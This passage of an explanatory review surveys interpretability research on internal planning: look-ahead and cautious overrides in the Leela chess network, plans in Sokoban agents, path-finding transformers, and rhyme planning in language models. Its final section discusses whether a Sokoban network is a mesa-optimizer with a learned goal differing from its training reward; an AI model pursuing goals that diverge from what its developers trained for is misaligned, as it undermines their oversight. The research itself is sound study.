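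They also expected a network that learned to search to start discarding patterns at some point during training. A network that relies on patterns improves by storing more of them, whereas a search algorithm needs less stored knowledge. Small networks trained on toy tasks sometimes do start discarding patterns, but p.b. didn't think that Leela had. Jenner saw no such turning point on his continuum, though he agreed that Leela probably uses most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

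By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. disagreed less about Leela than about how to describe it. Both thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength, and Jenner couldn't name an experiment whose results they would clearly predict differently. They still disagreed about whether "look-ahead" is a good name for broad, reusable mechanisms that represent future moves, and whether p.b.'s test justified ruling anything out. Jenner's use of the term seems reasonable as long as it isn't taken to mean that Leela can calculate every forced line.

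Researchers have had a similar disagreement about how language models do arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different properties of the numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of suitable answers, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. In Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to get most answers right, and 91% of these neurons matched a recognisable heuristic. Accuracy on the problems a heuristic applied to was about 95%, and disabling all the neurons for that heuristic lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points.

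But Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much more like an algorithm in two of the same models and a close relative of a third. These models represent each number partly by its position on several circles, one of which repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the last digit. They add two numbers by combining the rotations, as if turning the hand of a clock. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different task, notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. Researchers still disagree about how a network adds two-digit numbers, so it isn't surprising that they also disagree about chess.

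### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In a comment on Jenner's post, p.b. proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced mate. The mate-prediction examples would exclude one tactical motif, but the move-choice examples would include it. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it has learned and find the mate at the end. One that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect the motif with mate, and p.b. expected it to fail almost completely. Jenner expected the trained network to succeed if the motif was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

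Success wouldn't settle the question, though, because the two outputs would share most of the network. The mate prediction could use a feature the network had developed for choosing moves, without following any line of play. A better test would withhold a combination of familiar elements from both tasks, such as every position where a bishop's retreat stops a rook's mate, and repeat the experiment with broader classes of positions. The point where the network began to fail would show roughly where it lies on Jenner's continuum.

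The closest published experiment is by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's choices after removing every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or one player's two bishops on squares of the same colour. It then solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that gap is barely larger than chance could produce.

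The network clearly hadn't just memorised whole positions. But a third queen moves like any other queen, and most familiar tactics still work when there is one on the board, so the experiment didn't withhold a tactical motif. On much stranger boards with up to 15 white knights, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. (This is a harsh measure, because many moves on such a board are probably about equally good.)

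Random positions are another way to remove familiar patterns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses them to test language models, with fewer pawns than usual because much of what players recognise is pawn structure. The same design would work for testing Leela, but it wouldn't remove small tactical patterns such as pins, which can also arise in random positions.

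p.b. also suggested fine-tuning Leela on help-mates, problems where Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. A general look-ahead algorithm should adapt to this changed aim much more easily than a store of ordinary chess patterns. Jenner expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of things closer to pattern recognition. Fast learning alone would therefore prove little.

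Checking which moves the fine-tuned network finds would be more informative. When Miłosz and colleagues gave BT4 extra training, the two versions they examined learned to choose about 41% of the missed solutions to which BT4 had originally given a probability above 30%. They learned none of the 390 solutions that had started below 5%. The training had reordered moves that already had a reasonable probability. In a help-mate, Black's correct moves are usually terrible by normal standards, so a network that found them in unfamiliar positions after a little training would be doing more than this kind of reordering.

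Failing at a game with a changed aim would be weaker evidence of pattern recognition. Mészáros and colleagues had their network play Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Without retraining, it finished below even the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine built for such variants. But ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde at all, even though it searches, because its aim of checkmating the king is built in.

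## What happens when the chess network's look-ahead conflicts with its learned preferences?

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, where its look-ahead and final choice agree, while Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that it fails. In thousands of these, the network ranks the right move first partway through its computation but outputs a different move at the end. The look-ahead still seems to work in most of these positions, so something else in the network must outweigh it.

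### Reading a move after every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. A language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix W to get a score for each word or word fragment that could come next. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations h after an earlier layer ℓ:

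scoresₗ = W · hₗ

The highest score shows roughly which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This can mislead, because an earlier layer may store information in a different format from the one W can decode. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked words from early layers are hard to trust. Even a sensible reading shows only what information is present at a layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that such a reading doesn't show what the model uses internally, and that later layers may overwrite the information.

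Leela needs a modified version. Each of its layers first moves information between squares through the attention heads and then processes each square separately in a feed-forward step. The network rescales the activations after both steps, so activations from a middle layer haven't yet gone through all the rescaling that comes before the policy head. Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the network run to the end, but set to zero everything that the later layers would have added and kept only their rescaling. They then applied the policy head to all 64 squares. (The layers have numbers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

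The lens that Sandmann and colleagues used has no trained parts. A common fix for the format problem is the tuned lens, described in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the model's final output. It would be unsuitable here because the training penalises the disagreements between middle layers and final output that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

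To check that the readings were meaningful, the researchers had the policies from different layers play chess against one another. The policy taken from the input, before any layer had run, got an Elo rating of 351. Ratings rose to 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13, and the complete network reached 2268. Readings that were mostly noise wouldn't improve like this. But the ranking of moves changed a lot along the way, and a middle layer's ranking had little correlation with the final one until around layer 12.

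Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) first published this work as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, presenting abandoned solutions as one sign of this uneven progress. In the late 2026 version, they investigate why the network abandons them.

### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles with a weak network, much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They kept puzzles where the right first move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% in the position where that move was due. This left 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filter.

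In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen on f1. The table shows the percent probability of each of four moves at different depths in the network.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (forces mate) | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
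| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, but this has nothing to do with look-ahead. At that point the network gives 98% of the probability to the queen's four possible captures, and the top one happens to win. The jump in layer 12 is more interesting, because the network drops the other tempting capture there and keeps the one that leads to mate. The last two layers then replace it with a losing retreat.

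Of the 8,648 puzzles with forgotten solutions, 87.3% have a solution that involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The filter favours sacrifices, so an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solutions in solved puzzles. The full network solves 88.6% of the set, and other figures from Sandmann and colleagues imply that roughly 450 of its 1,140 or so failures were forgotten solutions.

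The network's value head usually rates the move that the policy head drops higher than the move the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues used the value head to evaluate the position after each move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it predicted a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the one the network played.

The value head made those predictions one move later, after the sacrifice, so they don't show that the network rated the puzzle position as winning and still played something else. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss, so it misses the win too. In solved puzzles, it gives 63.0% for a win. Leela's training games used search, which would nearly always have found the winning move, so an accurate value head would have predicted a win in the puzzle position.

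That supports part of p.b.'s case, namely that a network that had worked out a forced win would also predict one. But the network could still have worked out the win in a middle layer, because the value head reads only the final activations, after the last layers have changed them.

### Is look-ahead still working?

With more than a dozen intermediate readings for each puzzle, some layer will occasionally rank the right move first by luck, or because it favors captures. But many of the right moves are lost in a single step at the very end, which suggests that luck and a bias toward captures aren't the full explanation. After layer 13, the right move ranks first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles. The last layer's attention step raises this to 63.4%, and the feed-forward step that follows lowers it to zero.

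Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network still gives the right move some probability in these positions, so they could measure whether interfering with look-ahead lowers that probability further.

Activation patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In the middle and late layers, patching the square where the third move lands had a much larger effect than patching most other squares. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use.

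On the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the drop probably comes from the puzzles being harder to read.

The attention entry in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square was still important. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 entries in the head. In the example, cutting it lowered the probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%.

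This test is most useful at layer 13, before the right move has disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues used the 2,068 puzzles where the right move ranked first at that layer and patching had detected look-ahead. Cutting the L12H12 entry displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in the head. When they also cut the corresponding entry in a layer 13 head that partly does the same job, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% in the control for this double cut.

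Look-ahead helps rank the right move first in a good share of these puzzles. The 44.4% is a lower bound because the information may also travel by other paths, but simpler heuristics could still have ranked the move first in many puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". That seems right for some of the forgotten puzzles, but it hasn't been shown for the rest.

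### Steering against caution

The quiet replacement moves suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the late layers prefer safe play. To measure this, they borrowed the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of the Stockfish engine, such as the safety of each king and the threats that each side is making. If c(s) is the value of one such term in position s, and π is the policy read from layer ℓ, then the layer's preference for that term is

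Δcₗ = Σ πₗ(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves m. This is how much the term would change on average if the layer chose the move. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

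The shift could be a coincidence, so they tried to reverse it. For each term, they worked out which direction in activation space most increases the full network's preference for it, using ordinary game positions and no puzzles. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations at every square while the network was running:

h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. This is a large change, half as long as a typical activation vector.

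The intervention raised the network's solve rate on the 10,000 ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set, none of which Sandmann and colleagues had used to choose the setting. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

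Nearly all the solutions to these puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any change that favours such moves should help, whether or not it has anything to do with safety. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the ordinary set for which no layer had found the answer, so there was no earlier solution to recover. Part of the improvement must therefore come from a general bias towards aggressive moves, which helps in puzzles because people select them for spectacular wins.

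Sandmann and colleagues tested this objection by measuring how strongly each Stockfish term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Terms that separated these moves more strongly were somewhat better for steering, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this could explain. The fourth, which measures the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than expected.

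The strongest evidence that steering acts on the late change in the network's preferred move comes from an edit much earlier in the network, at layer 2. The edit increased the weight the network gives to how exposed the opponent's king is, and it recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the ordinary set. The probability of the right move stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds arose in the final layer. The edit mostly weakened the final layer's shift away from the right move and did little to increase support for that move in earlier layers.

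A learned preference for caution seems to cause many of these failures, but how the network implements that preference is still unknown. Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and they describe the position one move ahead, so "safety" is a label people gave to a direction that works.

### Comparing the network with its training target

Leela's policy head learned to match a tree search's visit counts, not to solve puzzles, and perhaps the search would also have given the quiet moves more visits. If so, the network imitated the search correctly, and the mistake was in the training target its developers chose.

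Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network's final output gave that move a median probability of only 15.9%. Measured by the training loss, the policy read from layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output was in 77.5% of these puzzles.

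If these positions had come up in training, the training objective would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably never did. The network learned a preference that was right for most of its training positions and applied it to others where it is wrong, which is a failure to generalise. This only partly rules out the training objective as the cause, because training minimises the average loss over the positions that occur. A cautious habit that lowers the loss in a thousand ordinary positions will persist even if it would lead to a bad move in a rare one.

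In actual play, the search repairs most of the damage. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the whole engine plays the right first move, by the number of positions it may examine and the layer that supplies the policy.

| Positions examined | Forgotten, final output | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final output | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
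| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The first row describes the network without search, and its two extreme values follow from how Sandmann and colleagues defined the two sets. Across both sets, the network without search finds the right move in 73% of the puzzles from its final output and in 68% from layer 13. So even among these difficult puzzles, the last layer corrects more mistakes than it makes. With a search of eight positions, layer 13 does better than the final output, at 92% compared with 88%, presumably because the search can reject a bad sacrifice but is slow to find a good one that the policy gives little probability.

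### Does the override show a second goal?

Leela's look-ahead can raise the probability of the right move without determining which move the network plays. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it chooses the moves would predict the wrong move in every puzzle where it is overruled. Of the three accounts of a planning network's objective, this best fits the one in which look-ahead is one influence among many learned heuristics.

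Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, so distrusting them is a good way to win. The network's caution therefore doesn't show that it has a second goal of staying safe. Similarly, a human player who knows that she often miscalculates might decline a sound sacrifice even though her only aim is to win. She has two kinds of evidence about how to win, and in this case she trusts the wrong one. The ratings support this single-goal reading, since the complete network is about 600 Elo points stronger than the policy from layer 13, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 97%. However, the last layer does much more than add caution, so its caution can't explain the whole gap.

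A player who was cautious only to win would stop being cautious when she had nothing to lose. In the queen sacrifice example, the value head gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing, and 98.9% after the queen retreats to c8. By its own estimate, the network has almost nothing to lose from a failed sacrifice, yet it retreats. This looks more like a habit than a calculation about risk. However, this is only one position, and on average the value head rates a draw as the most likely result in the forgotten puzzles, so the network often does have something to lose. Sorting the puzzles by the value head's prediction would show whether the preference for quiet moves weakens when the predicted result is a loss.

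We also don't know how far these findings extend beyond Leela. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten solutions in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one. They could not test whether the override depends on how Leela rescales its activations, because no Leela networks rescale them the way most language models do.

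## Have internal plans been found in other networks?

Most of the evidence for internal plans comes from the DRC(3,3) in Sokoban and Leela's transformer in chess. If only those two networks had plans, the plans might be a quirk of their designs. Researchers have also looked for plans in simpler Sokoban networks, a second grid game, a small transformer that finds paths, and language models. They found signs of plans in many of these, but the evidence is patchier outside Sokoban and path-finding.

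### Other networks that play Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained two other DRCs that, like the DRC(3,3), run layers nine times in total before each move. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%.

DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) both passed the main tests. Probes on one square of the memory predicted future moves much better than probes on the raw board. The predictions improved during thinking steps, and editing the memory could make the agent take a longer route. However, five thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve an extra 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) only an extra 0.8%.

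In DRC(9,1), the routes of the boxes show up clearly only in layers 6 to 8, and the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9. Editing a box's route worked far better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network can change its plan for the boxes only in layer 6, and that later layers use this plan to work out the agent's moves.

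Taufeeque and colleagues examined the smallest version, DRC(1,1), which applies one layer once per move. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 72 out of 100. It predicted the next few pushes well but was worse at distant ones. The plan still improved during thinking steps, and the agent still paced. Thinking steps removed just over 60% of its early cycles, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3).

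Both teams also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It has no memory, so it must compute its plan from scratch before every move.

The ResNet that Bush and colleagues studied had 24 blocks. Probes for the boxes' routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network plans the pushes before the walking. Edits made with the probe vectors redirected the agent once the team multiplied the vectors by four. These edits worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there, perhaps because later blocks refine whatever plan they receive.

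The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained had nine larger blocks and about 3 million weights. A probe with access to all the blocks had an F1 score of 84.5 and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The network solved almost as many ordinary levels as DRC(3,3) (97.9% compared with 99.3%) but far fewer medium ones (59% compared with 77%).

The two papers describe planning in a ResNet differently, mostly because they measured different things. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the ResNet has a plan but doesn't improve it with extra time and doesn't pace, while Bush and colleagues describe something like the DRC's step-by-step planning. A network without memory can't gain anything from waiting, but both teams found that the plan improves from block to block within a single pass. The papers differ more in their evidence that the plan controls behaviour. Taufeeque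 and colleagues call the ResNet's plan causal but report only probes for it, so the evidence for control comes from the edits by Bush and colleagues.

| Network | Probes find a plan | Plan improves | Edits change the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, mostly short-range | Over thinking steps | Not reported |
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Over ticks | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in later layers | Over thinking steps | Yes |
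| ResNet, 24 blocks | Yes | Over blocks | Yes |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Yes | Over blocks | Not reported |

These results make it unlikely that planning in Sokoban depends on the DRC's memory or on its repeated use of the same weights. However, all five networks are convolutional, so they share the DRC's grid-shaped layout.

### A second grid game

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan. The agent moves through a randomly generated maze of 13 by 13 squares, eating food while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for the next 20 turns.

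The team found little with the probe that had worked in Sokoban, which predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter each square. They then tried other targets and found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. In the examples they show, the predicted squares usually form a connected path, often towards a pill or a ghost that the agent can eat. The path changes more than in Sokoban, as one would expect when ghosts are moving.

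Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They didn't edit the activations, so they can't tell whether the agent acts on the paths. Trying several targets also makes it easier to find one that works by chance, and they suspect that the targets they found only correlate with what the network actually represents.

### AI agents repeat the investigation

A finding is also more convincing if other investigators reach it without being told the answer. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether agents like it form internal plans. The six were built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked in a shared research environment called Station. They had no internet access and were not given the results of the original Sokoban study, which Chung co-wrote with Bush.

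Before the runs began, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 items. Four are about what probes can read from the network, four about how the plan forms and changes, and three about edits to it.

On average, the Station agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 items, or 75.8%. They did better on probing than on the other two groups of items, and they failed to discover that routes grow from both ends. Two other AI research systems, given the same question and similar experiment time, recovered between 6% and 19%.

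The score partly measures how closely the agents copied the original method, since several items concern the type of probe, edit or level. The models may also have seen the original paper in training, because it came out in 2025 and they are from 2026. But simple recall doesn't explain the results well, because the agents missed the finding about bidirectional search even though the paper's abstract mentions it, and the other systems recovered very little with the same or similar models.

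Du and Chung report no new finding about planning from the agents' work on Sokoban. One of the original authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. Du and Chung's novel result comes from another project, on how language models pass traits to one another through unrelated training data. Station is therefore a partial replication of the planning work, on the same kind of agent.

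### A transformer that finds paths in trees

Researchers have explained one small transformer much more completely than any of the Sokoban networks. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained it to find paths in trees with 16 nodes and analyzed it in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. It receives a list of the tree's connections, its root and a goal node, and must output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path on 99.7% of new ones.

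The first step is the hard one. From the root, several branches may look equally good, and the network can tell which is right only by working out where they lead. Going backwards is easier, because every node has just one parent. Suppose that the correct path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9 → 12. The network finds the first step like this:

1. Layer 1 stores each node's parent alongside the node, and copies the goal, 12, to the position where the network will produce its answer.
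2. Layer 2 looks up the connection that ends at 12 and copies its starting point, 9.
3. Layer 3 does the same for 9 and gets 7.
4. Layer 4 does the same for 7 and gets 4, which is a child of the root and therefore the right move.

In general, layer ℓ finds the node ℓ − 1 steps above the goal, so six layers can cover five steps. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that shared the node at that distance above the goal but otherwise differed. They replaced the output of the layer's attention head on one tree with its output on the other. If the head only finds that node, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all its performance.

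On longer paths, the network also works backwards from other nodes and stores the results at positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins these partial paths to the one from the goal. When the researchers replaced the stored partial paths with ones from other trees, the network's choices barely changed on paths of up to five steps but changed a lot on longer ones.

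When neither method reaches far enough, the network falls back on a heuristic of favouring children of the current node that have children of their own, since a node without any is a dead end unless it is the goal. The network therefore uses both a clear algorithm and a heuristic, and how much each contributes depends on the difficulty of the problem.

The network's backward chaining resembles the way the Sokoban network extends routes from targets, and it also works on several pieces in parallel. But the path-finding network learned from examples of correct paths, not from reward. It also never has to choose between two workable plans, because a tree has only one path between any two nodes.

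*A Mechanistic Analysis* describes what happens inside the network before it writes a node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows mathematically how a one-layer transformer can learn the same task by writing out its steps. The transformer traces the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. Longer written output replaces the extra layers, so in that case the plan is visible in the text.

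### Learning to search from reward

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that reward alone can teach a transformer to search in a simplified setting. The agent starts at the root of a tree it can't see. Each node that isn't a leaf has k branches, and the goal is at one of the leaves. The agent can go down a branch or back up, and learns only which node it has reached and whether it is an internal node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it repeats an action at the same node.

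The solution is depth-first search: following one branch to the end, backing up, and trying the next. Yang and colleagues show that two attention heads are enough to carry out this search. One head identifies the branches already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other favours going up at a wrong leaf and going down everywhere else.

A made-up example with three branches shows how the heads work together. At an internal node, the second head gives each branch 1 point and going up −3 points. The first head divides a penalty of 15 points equally among the branches the agent has tried.

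| Branches tried | Score of each tried branch | Score of each untried branch | Score of going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | −14 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −6.5 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | – | −3 |

An untried branch has the highest score as long as one remains. Once the agent has tried all three, going up does. With larger numbers in the same proportions, the agent almost always picks the action with the highest score.

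The proof covers training in two stages. The agent first trains on trees with one level of branches, where it learns to go back up from wrong leaves and avoid repeating itself. The root is the only internal node in these trees, so the agent never has to go up from one. Its success rate on trees of depth l is therefore at most on the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹, which falls quickly as trees get deeper. Training on trees with two levels then strengthens the penalty enough for the agent to back out of exhausted branches. After that, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, for ε as small as one likes, on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit.

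The proof needs strong assumptions. The transformer is simplified, its trainable weights all start at zero, the vectors that represent nodes and actions are perpendicular to one another, and the goal is equally likely to be down any branch. The researchers also choose when to move to deeper trees, and they freeze most of the weights in the second stage. In simulations with three branches per node, training gave similar results on trees up to four levels deep.

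Yang and colleagues also studied goals that are more likely to be down some branches than others. They proved that, with a suitable discount factor, the optimal policy is to try the likelier branches first, and that the transformer can carry out this policy. The evidence that training finds it comes from simulations.

This result differs from the internal planning in Sokoban. The agent in the proof searches by moving around the tree, and its record of past moves serves as its memory. It can't represent a sequence of future moves before acting because it can't see the tree. The proof therefore shows that reward can produce a systematic search procedure, but not that reward produces search inside a network.

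### Planning in language models

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so choosing a rhyme early and writing towards it helps the model end a line of verse with a rhyme that makes sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, sometimes does this. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active in the model before it began the second line, which it then ended with that word. The researchers had expected it to write with little forethought.

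The researchers tested the finding by editing the features. According to Anthropic's summary, when they removed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The edits changed the words leading up to the last one as well as the last word itself. Still, the researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied.

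In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used both effects to define planning. A model plans if it represents a later word internally and that representation causes it to write both the word and a suitable lead-up. A successful probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and that model needs no plan.

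Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The smallest two always produced "a", and only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Strengthening them helped models that had failed, including medium-sized ones, so those models seem to have part of the mechanism.

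*What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar effect in all 23 models it covers. Steering a model towards a different noun also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. This is good evidence that many models can plan over a very short distance.

The evidence for planning a whole line is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom planned far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and more accurately in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. In that model, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the end of the first line to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads.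 The other models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) failed to reproduce the Claude result in small open models. Edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of 444 word pairs. The models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it. They may also be too small to plan, or they may store plans in a form the method can't detect.

The negative results show that writing good rhymes isn't evidence of planning, but they don't undermine the evidence from the edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All these models are far weaker than the best current ones, so they are a poor guide to how far ahead the best models plan. Even in the positive cases, the plan is usually a single target word, much less than the sequence of pushes in Sokoban.

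### When networks seem to develop plans

The clearest cases suggest that a few conditions favour internal plans, most obviously enough computation before each action. The path-finding transformer can trace only one step per layer, and DRC(1,1) represents distant pushes poorly. This computation can come from different layers, as in the ResNets and DRC(9,1), so a network doesn't have to repeat the same weights.

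Irreversible moves probably matter too, because they make it harder to learn from mistakes within an episode. A Sokoban agent can ruin a level with one push, and a language model that has written "a" can't go back and change it to "an". In the hidden tree of Yang and colleagues, the agent can back out of any wrong branch, so trial and error works well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the agent also can't see the tree, which leaves it little to plan with.

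The third condition is that the network's structure matches the rules of the task. Sokoban's rules are local, which suits a convolutional layer. In the path-finding task, attention can look up a node's parent in one step, so the transformer can climb the tree by repeating this lookup. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

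This match also makes plans easier to find, because researchers can guess where a grid-shaped network stores them. A network without such a layout might have plans that nobody has thought to look for, so the pattern in the known cases may exist partly because plans are easier to find in grid-shaped networks.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Training the same DRC on a version of Sokoban in which the agent can also pull boxes could isolate the effect of irreversible moves. The board and the network would stay the same, but most mistakes would no longer be permanent. If the plans became shorter or disappeared, that would be much better evidence that irreversible moves matter than comparisons between different games are.

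## What does the Sokoban planner optimise, and is it the reward it was trained on?

Several kinds of network form plans, but researchers have traced plan selection in most detail in the DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network shows agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Earlier candidates included transformers that in effect fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, but the team considers these hardly agentic. The Sokoban network, by contrast, acts in an environment and plans ahead. In the team's view, it also has a learned value function that differs from the training reward in harmless ways.

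Taufeeque and colleagues repeat the claim in the slides for their conference talk, where they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and say their research aims to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. The abstract of the published paper doesn't mention mesa-optimizers. The team had already used the label in 2024, when they announced their copy of the agent, but they had mostly studied its behaviour by then. The 2019 definition concerns a system's internal structure, so the case for the label depends on what they later found in the weights.

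### Path activations as values

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can. For a single box, let Q(x, d) be the value of pushing it in direction d from square x. Then

Q(x, d) = reward for the push + γ · (highest Q at the next square)

Applying this rule repeatedly spreads value back from the target towards the box, one square at a time. The agent can then choose a direction by comparing the values at the box's square.

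The path channels work somewhat similarly, with positive activation coming from targets and negative activation from obstacles. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations collect information about a whole route at the square where the network chooses between directions.

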